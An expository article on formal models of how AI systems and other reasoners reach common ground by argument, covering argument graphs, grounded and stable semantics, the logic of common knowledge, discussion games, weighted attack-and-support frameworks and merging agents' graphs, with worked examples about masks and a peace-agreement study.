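# Formal models of how AI systems reach common ground by arguing

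## Contested claims, argument graphs and the logic of shared knowledge

Formal models of argument are mathematical accounts of how participants who disagree about a statement come to treat it as settled, or fail to. Logicians, philosophers, economists and computer scientists developed most of them with people or idealised reasoners in mind. They now have a second use, because developers set language models to argue with one another and need a way to determine the outcome. The developers hope to get more accurate answers or a record that a person can check. The participants' common ground is what they jointly treat as settled, but formal models differ on what this means and how arguing produces it.

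Suppose two AI systems consider the claim that everybody should wear at least a surgical mask during an epidemic. One starts out for it and the other against it, so the claim is contested, meaning that at least two participants start with different verdicts on it. They exchange reasons under a protocol, a set of rules that fixes who may say what, when the exchange ends and how to determine its outcome. Afterwards someone reports that the systems "accepted" the claim.

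Saying that two AI systems have reached common ground on a claim could mean that each now believes it. It could also mean only that both have asserted or conceded the claim on the public record and neither has retracted it, that a third party read the exchange and ruled for the claim, or that a larger group of systems accepted it by majority vote. Any of these can hold without the others. A system can concede a point it does not believe in order to end the exchange, a judge can rule against a debater who remains unconvinced, and a claim can win a vote without anyone changing their mind.

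The choice of how to get from arguments to a verdict has practical effects. Han, Xiong and Ma (2026), in *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making*, had language models predict the outcomes of human debates, from online discussions to Supreme Court cases, and compared several methods. One used a formula to compute an answer's strength from a graph of supporting and attacking arguments. In others, a language model judged the arguments or a majority vote decided. Across six datasets, the graph method was right 78.4% of the time, compared with 74.4% for a model that answered directly. Part of that lead came from a starting score that a separate model gave each answer, since accuracy fell when they removed the score. On the Supreme Court cases, a majority vote among five sampled answers was more accurate than the graph method, 83.6% to 81.0%.

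### Argument graphs

The standard tool for representing the structure of a dispute is the argument graph, which the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung calls an argumentation framework. It is a set of arguments with arrows showing which attacks which, and it leaves out everything else about them, including their wording, author and plausibility. Dung (1995) introduced it in *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, which set out to give a scientific account of an old saying, "The one who has the last word laughs best".

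A small graph about masks will serve as the running example. It comes from Herzig and Yuste Ginel (2021), in *Multi-Agent Abstract Argumentation Frameworks With Incomplete Knowledge of Attacks*, who use it for a debate on public health policy during the COVID-19 pandemic. It has five arguments:

- **a**: everybody should wear at least a surgical mask.
- **b**: surgical masks are in short supply.
- **c**: people can use home-made masks instead.
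- **b′**: surgical masks do not stop the wearer from getting infected.
- **c′**: surgical masks stop the wearer from infecting others.

In the graph c → b → a ← b′ ← c′, b and b′ are objections to a, and c and c′ are replies to those objections. The two replies work differently. If home-made masks will do, as in c, the shortage in b stops mattering. But b′ can be true even if c′ is too, because a mask might do nothing for its wearer and still protect everyone else. In that case b′ is no longer an effective objection to a. The graph has only one kind of arrow, so it doesn't show this difference.

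A set of arguments is conflict-free if no member attacks a member. A set defends an argument if every attacker of that argument is attacked by some member of the set. In the mask graph, {c} does not defend a, because c does not attack b′, but {c, c′} does. An extension is a set of arguments that can be accepted together under a stated rule. The literature contains many such rules, but two are enough here.

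The grounded extension grows from nothing. Write F(S) for the set of all arguments that S defends. Start with the empty set, apply F, apply F again to the result, and stop when nothing changes. (In technical terms the grounded extension is the least fixed point of F.) On the mask graph:

1. F(∅) = {c, c′}. The empty set defends exactly those arguments that have no attackers.
2. F({c, c′}) = {a, c, c′}. Both objections to a now have an attacker in the set, so a comes in.
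3. F({a, c, c′}) = {a, c, c′}. Nothing changes, and the procedure stops.

The stable rule is a test rather than a procedure. A set of arguments is a stable extension if it is conflict-free and attacks every argument outside it. Any stable extension of the mask graph must contain c and c′, because nothing attacks them. It must therefore exclude b and b′, which c and c′ attack. With both objections excluded, nothing in the set attacks a, so a must be in it too. The only stable extension is {a, c, c′}, the same set as before.

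In a finite graph without cycles, the grounded and stable rules always agree, because each argument's verdict follows from the verdicts on its attackers. They can disagree when there are cycles, as in a well-known example Dung uses about Richard Nixon, who was presumably not a pacifist because he was a Republican, but presumably was one because he was a Quaker. These two arguments attack each other, so the grounded extension is empty and there are two stable extensions, each containing one argument. A reasoner who wants a single answer must decide whether to accept an argument only if it appears in every stable extension (sceptical acceptance) or if it appears in at least one (credulous acceptance). Every graph has a grounded extension, though it may be empty, but some graphs have no stable extension, such as one whose only argument attacks itself.

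Developers are applying the grounded rule to AI output. *Beyond Natural Language* (He and Liu, 2026) describes a language in which AI research agents declare their claims, evidence, inferences and known objections. A checker turns the declarations into an argument graph and gives each claim a status. A claim is "justified" if a complete argument for it survives, "defeated" if every such argument fails, and "contested" if the arguments deadlock as in the Nixon case. It is a "gap" if nobody has supplied a complete argument for it. He and Liu state that a status describes the declared case for a claim and does not establish that the claim is true.

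The same caution applies to the mask example. If we add an argument that home-made masks filter too little to be of use, and it attacks c, then b has a defender and argument a loses its defence against b. The grounded extension no longer contains a. Whether a is accepted therefore depends on which arguments and arrows someone has put into the graph.

### Who knows what, and who knows that they know

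An argument graph does not represent the participants. A logic of knowledge is needed to express that one system has noticed an attack and another has not, or that both have noticed it but neither knows that the other has. The usual logic rests on the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka's idea that an agent knows something if it is true in every situation the agent considers possible. *An Introduction to Logics of Knowledge and Belief* (van Ditmarsch, Halpern and colleagues, 2015) presents this idea in textbook form. A possible-worlds model consists of a set of situations, called worlds, a list of what is true in each, and a record of which worlds each agent cannot rule out at each world. "Agent i knows p", written Kᵢp, holds at a world if p is true at all the worlds that i cannot rule out there.

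*Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) uses the muddy children puzzle to distinguish kinds of group knowledge. In a two-person version, Alice and Bob can each see the other's forehead but not their own. Let m be the statement that at least one of them has a muddy forehead.

| World | Alice | Bob | m | Alice confuses it with | Bob confuses it with |
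|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | muddy | muddy | true | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | muddy | clean | true | 4 | 1 |
| 3 | clean | muddy | true | 1 | 4 |
| 4 | clean | clean | false | 2 | 3 |

Alice and Bob are both muddy, so the actual world is 1. Alice sees mud on Bob and considers worlds 1 and 3 possible. Since m is true in both worlds, she knows m. Bob considers worlds 1 and 2 possible and also knows m. So everyone knows m, which logicians write Em.

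Alice does not know that Bob knows m. She cannot rule out world 3, where her own forehead is clean. In that world, Bob would see no mud and could not rule out world 4, where m is false, so he would not know m. "Everyone knows that everyone knows m", or E²m, is therefore false.

A proposition p is common knowledge, written Cp, when everyone knows p, everyone knows that everyone knows p, and so on at every level. In a possible-worlds model, Cp holds exactly when p is true at every world reachable from the actual one by a chain of steps, where each step goes to a world that some agent cannot tell apart from the current one. Alice cannot tell world 1 from world 3, and Bob cannot tell world 3 from world 4, where m is false. So m is not common knowledge at world 1, even though both of them know it there.

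Now their father says, in front of both children, that at least one of them is muddy. Both already knew this, but the announcement deletes world 4, so m is then true in every world the chains reach. If the father repeatedly asks them whether they can prove that they are muddy, both answer no the first time. Each then reasons that if their own forehead were clean, the other would have answered yes, so both answer yes the second time. Without the announcement, they would answer no every time. Halpern and Moses point out that telling each child privately would not have helped either.

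Ordinary messages can also fail to produce common knowledge. In an example from van Ditmarsch and colleagues, Ann emails Bob the date of a dinner and Bob reads it. Both know the date, but Ann does not know that Bob knows. Bob replies to reassure her, and she reads the reply, but now Bob does not know that she has read it. Each further reply adds one level of knowledge about what the other knows but leaves the next level unsettled, so they would do better to talk by phone.

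In Herzig and Yuste Ginel's set-up of the mask debate, two agents know different parts of the argument graph. Before either has spoken, both know that c attacks b, and one of them knows that the other knows it. Their public view is still empty, because it includes only the parts of the graph that participants have openly stated and that are common knowledge among them.

The logic assumes highly idealised agents who know only truths, know what they know and what they do not know, and know every logical consequence of what they know. A logic of belief drops the first condition, since beliefs can be false, but usually keeps the last. The weakest notion of group belief is mutual belief, which means that everyone believes the claim, whatever they think the others believe. This definition follows the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001), where "mutual knowledge" implies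 nothing about what anyone thinks the others know. Many writers on conversation use "mutual belief" for a stronger notion that involves several, or infinitely many, levels of belief about belief.

### Where the idea of common ground comes from

The philosopher Paul Grice introduced the term "common ground" to the study of conversation in lectures he gave in 1967. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Ground in Pragmatics* (2024) traces the idea back at least to C. S. Peirce. In the 1970s Robert Stalnaker modelled common ground as the set of possible worlds still open given what the speakers have agreed on. A successful assertion removes the worlds in which it is false. If Betty and Barney agree that today will be dry but have not settled whether it will be warm enough to swim, their common ground contains warm worlds and cold ones. Betty then reads out a forecast of 24 degrees,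 which removes the cold ones. This model does not distinguish between people who share beliefs openly and people who merely happen to have the same opinions.

David Lewis had already addressed that difference in *Convention* (1969), building on Thomas Schelling's work on games in which players win by making the same choice. Lewis proposed a public basis for shared belief, such as a spoken agreement to meet at noon. Everyone has reason to believe that the basis holds, the basis gives everyone reason to believe that everyone has such reason, and it gives everyone reason to believe the claim. With some assumptions about shared standards of reasoning, these three conditions are enough to generate the endless series. Lewis called the result common knowledge but later regretted the term, since what people share in this way may not be knowledge, or even true.

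In *Common Ground*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, the psychologist Herbert Clark (2025) argues that people cannot hold in their heads the endless series of statements about what each person knows the others know. For two people, the first four levels already contain 30 separate statements, and for ten people, more than 11,000. Instead, speakers seek evidence of understanding until they have enough for the purpose at hand, a process Clark calls grounding. When Roger asks Nina whether she and her husband have a car, she checks that she heard him right, he confirms, and only then does she take the question as common ground and answer it. Grounding secures understanding, but not necessarily agreement. Two debaters can fully ground the fact that one of them has made a claim and still disagree about the claim as much as before.

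*An agent-based model of the formation and evolution of common ground* (2026) notes that authors still use "shared knowledge", "common knowledge" and "common ground" in different ways. Three rival accounts treat common ground as knowledge, belief or commitment. If it is knowledge, nothing false can belong to it, which seems too strict, because it can be common ground between two people that Napoleon was Greek. Belief allows for error, but if the series of beliefs about each other's beliefs has no end, it seems to require infinitely many beliefs of each participant, and some theorists stop the series after about three levels. On the third account, common ground is what the parties have publicly committed themselves to stand by.

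Belief and commitment can differ in ordinary life. A liar is committed to what he says but does not believe it. If a driver stopped for speeding asks whether "we can settle this right now", both parties believe he has offered a bribe, but he can still deny it. The choice of reading matters even more for AI systems. Two language models that have each written "agreed" share a commitment on the third reading, whether or not either has beliefs, but on the other two readings the exchange may have produced no common ground.

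Five formal accounts model how agents reach common ground. In argumentation theory, a claim is accepted when an argument for it survives attack in the argument graph under a rule such as grounded semantics. Dialogue logic uses commitment stores, which are public lists of what each participant has asserted or conceded and not withdrawn. In epistemic logic, common ground is what the debate has made common knowledge. The agreement theorems, which began with the economist Robert Aumann in 1976, concern agents who start with the same probabilities, see different evidence and tell one another how likely they now think the claim is. In judged debate, a method from AI safety research, AI debaters argue before a weaker judge, who decides the outcome.

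## Acceptance as surviving attack in an argument graph

Argumentation theory treats a claim as settled when every available objection to it has been answered. A single objection that nobody can answer defeats the claim, however many others have been answered. The theory ignores who raised an objection, how many participants share it and whether anyone sincerely holds it. Acceptance is therefore a property of the argument graph, and an observer can work it out for two language models without first deciding what, if anything, they believe.

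The grounded extension is the least fixed point of a function, but that fact is unlikely to persuade a participant who began on the other side to accept its arguments. Caminada and Podlaszewski offer a better reason in *Grounded Semantics as Persuasion Dialogue*. They write that classical logic is based on truth, whereas argumentation is about what someone can defend in rational discussion. They support this with a game in which a proponent can successfully defend exactly those arguments that belong to the grounded extension.

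### A game against a maximally sceptical opponent

The proponent and the opponent can both see the graph, and they argue about how to label it. Each argument can be labelled in (accepted), out (rejected) or undecided. A labelling is complete if each argument is in exactly when all its attackers are out, and out exactly when at least one attacker is in. Caminada and Podlaszewski regard each complete labelling as a reasonable position. Dung's Nixon example has three: accept the Republican argument and reject the Quaker one, do the reverse, or leave both undecided. The mask graph has only one, with a, c and c′ in and both objections out.

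The game has four moves. The proponent opens with "claim", asserting that the main argument is in. The opponent can ask "why" an argument has the label that the proponent gave it. The proponent replies with "because", justifying the label "in" by saying that all the argument's attackers are out, or the label "out" by naming one attacker that is in. The opponent can also "concede". Whatever the players assert or concede goes into their commitment stores.

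The opponent is as stubborn as the rules allow. They concede that an argument is in only after conceding that all its attackers are out, and that it is out only after conceding that one of its attackers is in. On the mask graph, the game goes as follows:

1. The proponent claims that a (everybody should wear a mask) is in.
2. The opponent asks why.
3. The proponent answers that both objections, b (masks are in short supply) and b′ (they do not protect the wearer), are out.
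4. The opponent asks why b is out.
5. The proponent answers that c (home-made masks will do) is in.
6. The opponent concedes that c is in.
7. The opponent concedes that b is out.
8. The opponent asks why b′ is out.
9. The proponent answers that c′ (masks protect others) is in.
10. The opponent concedes that c′ is in.
11. The opponent concedes that b′ is out.
12. The opponent concedes that a is in, and the proponent wins.

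The opponent makes the first concession at move 6, about c. Nothing attacks c, so the condition that all its attackers are out holds trivially, and the opponent has nothing left to ask. The concession about b follows from the one about c, and once the opponent has also conceded about b′, it must concede a.

An argument belongs to the grounded extension exactly when every complete labelling labels it "in", so even a maximally sceptical agent must accept what the game proves. The game shows the opponent, step by step, that every reasonable position accepts a. The opponent can question any label but not the graph, so no move lets a player deny that c attacks b or that b′ attacks a.

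In the Nixon case, the proponent cannot win. They claim that the Republican argument is in because the Quaker argument is out, and the opponent asks why the Quaker argument is out. The only possible answer is that the Republican argument is in, which is the claim in dispute. The rules forbid the proponent from using any of their own claims as a reason before the opponent has conceded it, because otherwise the discussion would go in circles forever.

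Caminada and Podlaszewski prove that every such discussion of a finite graph ends, and that the proponent can win at least one discussion of an argument if and only if the argument is in the grounded extension. But winning can depend on the opponent's cooperation, as Caminada points out in *A Discussion Game for Grounded Semantics*. Suppose that two arguments, x and y, attack a claim. The only reply to x is an argument that y also attacks, but the proponent can answer y with an argument that nothing attacks. If the opponent asks about y first, the proponent defeats y and then uses that result against x. If the opponent asks about x first, the proponent has to rely on y being out before that is settled, which the rules forbid, and so loses even though the claim is in the grounded extension.

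Caminada's replacement game removes this dependence on luck. It also makes the opponent raise the objections to the proponent's claim, which the proponent had to do in the older game. The proponent says that an argument "has to be the case". The opponent says that an attacker "can be the case", and later either concedes the proponent's arguments or retracts the objections. The mask debate now takes ten moves, two for each of the five arguments.

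If the claim is in the grounded extension, the proponent has a strategy that wins however the opponent plays. The proponent first numbers the arguments by how far they are from arguments that nothing attacks. In the mask graph, c and c′ get 1, b and b′ get 2, and a gets 3. The proponent then answers each objection with the lowest-numbered accepted argument that attacks it.

A proponent who ignores the numbers can lose even when the claim is in the grounded extension. In one of Caminada's examples, the proponent can answer an objection with either of two arguments, one of which is deadlocked with a rival, like the two Nixon arguments. The proponent picks that one, the discussion starts to repeat itself, and the opponent wins, although the other reply would have proved the claim. So a win shows that the graph supports the claim, but a proponent can lose just by arguing badly. The same caution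 applies to any protocol that treats an AI debater's defeat as evidence against its claim.

### Soundness and completeness

A discussion game is sound for a rule of acceptance if the proponent can win only for arguments that the rule accepts, and complete if the proponent can win for all of them. In *Argumentation Semantics as Formal Discussion*, Caminada argues that a game should be both, so that the proponent has a winning strategy exactly when the rule accepts the argument. He wants this so that a medical system that recommends a drug, for example, can defend its advice against a doctor's objections instead of giving a mathematical fixed point as the justification.

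Different acceptance rules correspond to different kinds of discussion. In the Socratic game, unlike the grounded game, a player only has to show that they hold some reasonable position that includes the argument, while a questioner tries to trap them in a contradiction. In the Nixon case, a player can win the Socratic game for either the Republican or the Quaker argument, because each is part of a coherent position, but neither argument can win the grounded game. The standard for withstanding every objection therefore depends on whether the claim has to be unavoidable or only tenable.

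In these games the graph exists before anyone speaks. *A General Framework for Sound Assumption-based Argumentation Dialogues* (Fan and Toni, 2014) lets two agents build it as they talk. The agents exchange rules, assumptions, and contraries (statements that defeat an assumption) rather than whole arguments. An argument is a chain of rules from assumptions to a conclusion. It attacks another argument by proving the contrary of an assumption that argument relies on.

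Suppose one agent claims that everybody should wear a mask, offers the rule that they should if masks are available, and assumes that masks are available. The other agent declares "masks have sold out" to be a contrary of that assumption. It then builds an argument attacking the claim by adding the rule that masks have sold out if the pharmacies' figures are right, and assuming that the figures are right. The first agent can defeat this argument by stating as a fact that the figures are a month old and declaring this to be a contrary of the assumption that they are right. The agents can also build an argument that neither could have made alone, with one supplying a rule and the other the assumption it needs.

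Everything the agents say goes into a joint framework, and Fan and Toni prove that a successful dialogue is sound with respect to that framework under grounded, admissible and ideal acceptance. Admissible acceptance is the most lenient, requiring only that the claim belong to a conflict-free set that attacks all its attackers. Ideal acceptance is stricter, and grounded acceptance is the strictest. The proof turns the dialogue into a tree in which the proponent replies to every attack. If the tree is finite, the claim is in the grounded extension. In a Nixon-style deadlock, the same two arguments alternate down the tree without end, so the claim is admissible but neither ideal nor grounded.

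Soundness here is relative to what the agents have said. Fan and Toni assume that the agents share a logical language but not that they are honest, so an agent may utter rules it has made up. A successful dialogue between two systems that make up their rules is therefore as sound as one between two truthful systems.

Fan and Toni's theorems concern soundness. Ho and Schlobach (2025), in *Dialogue-Based Explanations for Logical Reasoning Using Structured Argumentation*, prove both soundness and completeness for their dialogue model, which also covers conflicts among more than two statements. Such conflicts are common. For example, if three passengers each claim one of two seats, any two of the claims can be met, but not all three. A graph in which each arrow runs from one argument to another cannot directly represent this conflict. Ho and Schlobach's model represents it by letting several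 arguments attack jointly.

The main example is a database with contradictory entries about a man called Victor. He teaches a graduate course, which makes him a full professor and so a researcher. He is also listed as a teaching assistant, and teaching assistants cannot be researchers. The proponent of "Victor is a researcher" answers this objection by noting that he teaches another course, which makes him a lecturer, and lecturers cannot be teaching assistants. The proponent wins, but someone defending the opposite view could win too, so the right conclusion is that Victor is possibly a researcher.

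### When the agents hold different graphs

Two agents who disagree about a claim often disagree about the graph itself. Pedersen and Dyrkolbotn (2014), in *Computing consensus*, think this may well be the more usual case. If two people both accepted that the Nixon arguments attack each other, they would have to admit that preferring one of them is arbitrary. People committed to a side instead say that the other side's argument fails and theirs does not, so the two sides draw different arrows in the graph.

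Pedersen and Dyrkolbotn model deliberation as the gradual construction of one joint graph out of the agents' separate ones. They place a single condition on it, which they call faithfulness: wherever all the agents agree that one argument attacks another, or agree that it does not, the joint graph must follow them. Every attack in the intersection of the agents' views therefore goes in, and no attack from outside their union does. Between those limits anything can happen. In particular, they do not require the majority to prevail, since a single dissenter sometimes convinces everyone else. (Taking a vote on the agents' verdicts, instead of merging their graphs, is another method with problems of its own.)

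In the version of the mask debate by Herzig and Yuste Ginel, agent 1 knows all four attacks and agent 2 knows only that c attacks b. The intersection of their views contains that one attack and the union contains all four. Three attacks are left open, which makes 2³ = 8 possible joint graphs. In all eight, c defeats b, so it makes no difference whether b attacks a. The verdict on a depends on the other two attacks:

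| Does b′ attack a? | Does c′ attack b′? | Number of graphs | Verdict on a |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 2 | accepted |
| no | yes | 2 | accepted |
| yes | yes | 2 | accepted |
| yes | no | 2 | rejected |

In two of the eight graphs, a is rejected, even though both agents accept it on their own graphs. Agent 1 knows of two objections and has an answer to each, and agent 2 knows of no objection. The rejection can happen when the deliberation includes agent 1's objection b′ but leaves out agent 1's answer to it. Faithfulness preserves the agents' unanimous views about attacks but not their unanimous verdict on a claim. An agent who wanted a to fail could cause the rejection by withholding the answer.

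Whether those two graphs are sensible outcomes depends on why agent 2's graph lacks the attacks. If agent 2 has considered c′ and denies that it attacks b′, the agents really disagree, and a joint graph without that arrow is a fair way to resolve it. If agent 2 has not noticed the attack, agent 1 should point it out, and then the union of the two views is the only reasonable result. Pedersen and Dyrkolbotn's model does not distinguish these cases. *A Note on Rich Incomplete Argumentation Frameworks* (2020) describes a similar model for a single reasoner who is sure of some attacks and unsure of others. Each way of settling the uncertain attacks yields a "completion", and the eight mask graphs could equally be the completions of one such reasoner's view.

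Herzig and Yuste Ginel's public view is stricter, because it includes the attack of c on b only once someone has stated it. In Pedersen and Dyrkolbotn's model, an attack that everyone recognises is automatically part of the debate, so this attack is in every joint graph before anyone has spoken.

Pedersen and Dyrkolbotn provide a logic for asking what can still happen, without trying to say which joint graph is correct. Its formulas express claims such as "someone can introduce p in a way that makes p accepted however q is then introduced". They prove that a computer can check such formulas even when there are infinitely many arguments, as long as every agent thinks each argument has only finitely many attackers.

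The logic also shows that whoever settles how a later argument relates to an earlier one decides the result of a deliberation. Suppose one agent thinks that p defeats q and another thinks that q defeats p. Either argument can then win if it is introduced second.

### Weighted graphs with attack and support

Weighted graphs, unlike the graphs described so far, let some arguments count more than others and let an objection partly succeed. In these graphs, which researchers call quantitative bipolar argumentation frameworks, arguments can support as well as attack one another. Each argument has a base score between 0 and 1, which is its plausibility before the others are considered. A formula turns the base scores into final strengths, starting with the arguments that nothing attacks or supports. Some developers use these formulas to compute language models' answers.

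One widely used formula is DF-QuAD, which Rago, Li and Toni (2023) set out in *Interactive Explanations by Conflict Resolution via Argumentative Exchanges*. It has two steps. The first combines all the attackers of an argument into one number and all its supporters into another. A single attacker keeps its own strength, two attackers with strengths x and y combine to x + y − xy, and further attackers join in the same way. Supporters combine by the same rule. Now write v₀ for the base score of the argument, v⁻ for the combined attack and v⁺ for the combined support. The second step gives the final strength:

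- if v⁻ ≥ v⁺, the strength is v₀ − v₀ × (v⁻ − v⁺);
- if v⁺ > v⁻, the strength is v₀ + (1 − v₀) × (v⁺ − v⁻).

A claim with a base score of 0.5 and one attacker of strength 0.8 gets a final score of 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.1. Adding a supporter of strength 0.6 reduces the difference between attack and support to 0.2, which raises the final score to 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.4. Adding a second attacker of strength 0.8 instead brings the combined attack to 0.8 + 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.96, which lowers the final score to 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.96 = 0.02.

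DF-QuAD can reject the mask policy even though the grounded rule accepts it and every objection to it has an answer. Suppose every argument in the mask graph has a base score of 0.5. Nothing attacks c and c′, so they stay at 0.5, and they lower b and b′ to 0.25 each. These two weakened objections combine into an attack of 0.25 + 0.25 − 0.0625 = 0.4375, which lowers a to about 0.28. The policy therefore fails if acceptance requires a strength above 0.5.

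Under the grounded rule an answered objection does no damage, but here it does less damage than it did before the reply. Raising the replies to full strength would reduce both objections to zero, but that would only return a to its starting score of 0.5. Without supporting arguments, a claim cannot rise above its base score even if every objection is refuted, so much depends on who sets the base scores.

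### Trading arguments until the stances match

Rago, Li and Toni use weighted graphs to model a machine and a human who disagree about the machine's output, such as a film recommendation. Each has a private graph with private base scores and possibly a private formula. An agent's stance on the claim is positive if the claim's strength in its graph is above 0.5, negative if below, and neutral at exactly 0.5. The agents take turns revealing an attack or a support from their own graphs. The other agent must add it to its graph, but can choose the base score of any argument that is new to it. Neither agent can take anything back. The exchange is resolved when the stances match, and unresolved if the agents give up or have nothing left to reveal.

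In the running example, the claim is x and there are five other arguments, three of which only one of the agents knows at the start:

| Argument | Role | Machine's base score | Human's base score |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | the claim | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| p | attacks x | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| q | supports x | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| r | supports p | 0.6 | does not know r |
| s | attacks p | does not know s | 0.6 |
| t | supports q | does not know t | 0.5 |

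The DF-QuAD formula gives x a strength of 0.34 for the machine and 0.71 for the human, so they disagree. The machine mentions p and the human mentions q, but neither learns anything. Then the machine reveals r. The human gives r a score of only 0.2, so the strength of x for the human falls only to 0.65. If the human had given r the maximum score, it would have fallen to 0.43 and the exchange would have ended there in the machine's favour.

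The human now has two arguments left, s and t. If the human reveals s, the stronger one, and the machine gives it the same base score as the human does, x reaches only 0.42 in the machine's graph. Revealing t instead raises x to 0.55, and the agents' stances on x match. The strongest argument is therefore not always the best one to use. The agents now agree on x but have settled little else, since the machine still rates the objection p at 0.92 and its graph does not contain s.

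Rago and colleagues then simulated 1,000 exchanges between agents for each setting. Each agent held 15 arguments from a common pool of 30, with random base scores and formulas. In all the settings below, the simulated human lowered the score of every new argument by 0.2 to imitate confirmation bias.

| Machine's behaviour | Human's behaviour | Base score the machine gives to new arguments | Exchanges resolved |
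|---|---|---|---|
| gives up to four direct reasons at once | says nothing | – | 8.6% |
| gives its strongest argument each turn | gives the most effective argument each turn | 0 | 18.8% |
| gives its strongest argument each turn | gives the most effective argument each turn | 0.5 | 42.2% |
| gives its strongest argument each turn | gives the most effective argument each turn | 1 | 55.5% |
| gives the most effective argument each turn | gives the most effective argument each turn | 0.5 | 48.4% |

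Two-way exchange and choosing arguments for their effect both helped resolve disagreements, but making the machine more credulous helped most. A machine that gave every new argument the maximum score resolved about three times as many disagreements as one that ignored new arguments, mostly by adopting the human's stance. The share of resolved exchanges in which the human ended up with the machine's original stance fell from 79.3% to 20.4%. Even with the most credulous machine, almost half of the exchanges stayed unresolved. Since the base scores were random, the arguments had no real merit. A high rate of agreement in this model is therefore a sign of trust and isn't evidence that the agents got closer to the truth.

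### Merging the graphs of people in conflict

In these exchanges, each agent keeps its own graph to the end. In *Argumentation for Common Ground*, Cavatorta and Rago (2026) instead merge the graphs of opposed citizens in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict into one graph to find peace agreements that both sides could accept.

An agreement is a set of clauses, and each citizen either endorses a clause or does not. An endorsed clause supports every agreement that contains it and attacks every agreement that leaves it out. A clause that the citizen does not endorse attacks the agreements that contain it and supports the rest. The citizen's reasons can attack or support the clauses and one another. Every agreement starts with a strength of 0.5. Cavatorta and Rago merge two citizens' graphs by taking their union, so that both citizens' clauses and reasons affect one shared list of agreements. An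 agreement belongs to the "zone of possible agreement" if its strength in the merged graph is above 0.5.

If two citizens disagree on every clause and their clause arguments are equally strong, each agreement has exactly as much support as opposition and the zone is empty, which seems right. When the strengths differ, a deal may be possible even though the citizens endorse opposite clauses. The worked example has two clauses, a freeze on settlement building and Palestinian recognition of Israel. A hypothetical Israeli endorses only recognition and a hypothetical Palestinian only the freeze. But each also has a reason that weakens their resistance to the clause they oppose, so the agreement with both clauses ranks first in the merged ranking.

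Cavatorta and Rago reject DF-QuAD and use another formula, QEM, because they require strict monotonicity, meaning that any extra support for an agreement should raise its strength and any extra opposition should lower it. QEM has this property, but DF-QuAD does not. In DF-QuAD, an attacker of strength 1 already brings the combined attack to its maximum, so a second attacker changes nothing.

A more serious problem is that the zone can include an agreement that one person finds unacceptable, as the paper's own example shows. The zone there contains the agreement with both clauses and the agreement with recognition but no freeze. The second is the Israeli citizen's favourite and comes last in the Palestinian citizen's ranking. In the Palestinian's own graph, everything that bears on it is an attack, so its strength there is below 0.5. It enters the zone because the Israeli's support is stronger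 than the Palestinian's opposition. A merged strength above 0.5 shows that the pooled reasons favour an agreement on balance, not that both people find it acceptable. If the zone admitted only agreements that also score above 0.5 in each citizen's own graph, it would contain just the agreement with both clauses, which is surely what a mediator is looking for.

Cavatorta and Rago tested the method on a survey in which 1,152 Israelis and 1,152 Palestinians ranked agreements made up of eight clauses. Across 64 agreements, the merged graph's ranking correlated moderately with the respondents' ranking (Spearman's coefficient 0.448). The clause strengths came from the same survey, which did not record respondents' reasons, so the test covered how the graph combines clauses but not how the method handles reasoning.

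The method did worse at picking out acceptable agreements. It placed 63 of the 64 agreements above the status quo, and a majority of respondents also preferred 87.3% of those to the status quo. Approving all 64 would have scored 87.5%, because the majority preferred 56 of them. Cavatorta and Rago acknowledge that this was an easy target.

For a second trial, they had a language model search published opinion polls for reasons and checked each one by hand. Each of the 29 resulting reasons had a base score equal to the share of people who gave it, so a view held by 69% of Palestinians scored 0.69. Free access to holy sites, the only change that both sides endorsed, appeared in more of the zone's agreements than any other clause. This is reassuring, but any credible method should find it. In real use, the method can still count reasons that several citizens share more than once, and citizens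 can shift the result in their own favour by hiding a willingness to compromise or exaggerating an objection.

### Do agents agree on what attacks what?

Most of these models let agents know different arguments but assume that they interpret the arguments they share in the same way. Rago and colleagues explicitly assume that any two agents who know the same two arguments see the same attack or support between them, or both see none. They leave the effect of this assumption on exchanges between machines and humans to future work. The *Online Handbook of Argumentation for AI* (2021) notes the same assumption in a well-known multi-agent model and its successors, in which agents who are aware of two arguments automatically see every conflict between them.

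The assumption is reasonable when the arguments are complete and formal. In Fan and Toni's dialogues, one argument attacks another when it proves the declared contrary of an assumption in the other, and any agent can check that. But the agents declare the contraries themselves, and the two may declare different contraries for the same assumption. The joint framework pools everything they declare, so in effect either agent can add an attack to the graph but neither can remove one.

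The assumption often fails in ordinary language. People leave premises unstated, which Herzig and Yuste Ginel give as one reason an agent may miss an attack. Another is that reasoners with limited skill overlook some conflicts even when everything is spelled out. An agent may also see an attack that isn't there. *Using Enthymemes to Fill the Gap between Logical Argumentation and Revision* (2016) describes a hearer who fills in the missing premises of a partly stated argument from her own beliefs. If one of her existing arguments conflicts with a premise she supplied, she sees an attack on a version of the argument that the speaker never had in mind. Language models argue in ordinary language and rarely state all their premises, so they can make both errors.

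In the mask debate, the arrow from c′ to b′ is open to dispute, because c′ (masks protect others) answers b′ (masks do not protect the wearer) without contradicting it. A careful reader might accept b′ as an objection but not count c′ as an attack on it, which gives one of the two graphs that reject a.

The same reader might prefer to treat c′ as direct support for the policy. An unweighted graph has no arrow for support, so a still fails. But in a weighted graph with every base score at 0.5, the change raises a from 0.28 to 0.44 under the DF-QuAD formula, because c′ helps a more by supporting it than by weakening b′. Two systems could accept the same sentences about masks and still reach different verdicts on the policy because they drew one arrow differently. In Caminada and Podlaszewski's game, an opponent who read c′ as direct support would have to concede at move 11 that b′ is out, and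 would have no move for objecting.

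## Common ground as a record of public commitments

In dialogue logic, common ground is what the participants have publicly committed to, whatever they privately believe. This definition is attractive for AI systems because anyone with the transcript can apply it. Participants who doubt the link between a reason and a conclusion can also challenge it, which they could not do in the games on a fixed argument graph.

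### Why "common knowledge" in argument is not knowledge

Walton and Macagno (2005), in *Common Knowledge in Argumentation*, argue that what people call common knowledge in an argument is shared commitment. In one of their examples, taken from Cicero, a man accused of a murder in Rome says that he was in Athens that day. He relies on the premise that nobody can be in both cities on the same day, which nobody in Cicero's time would have asked him to prove. Today he would have to argue for it, because the flight takes only a couple of hours.

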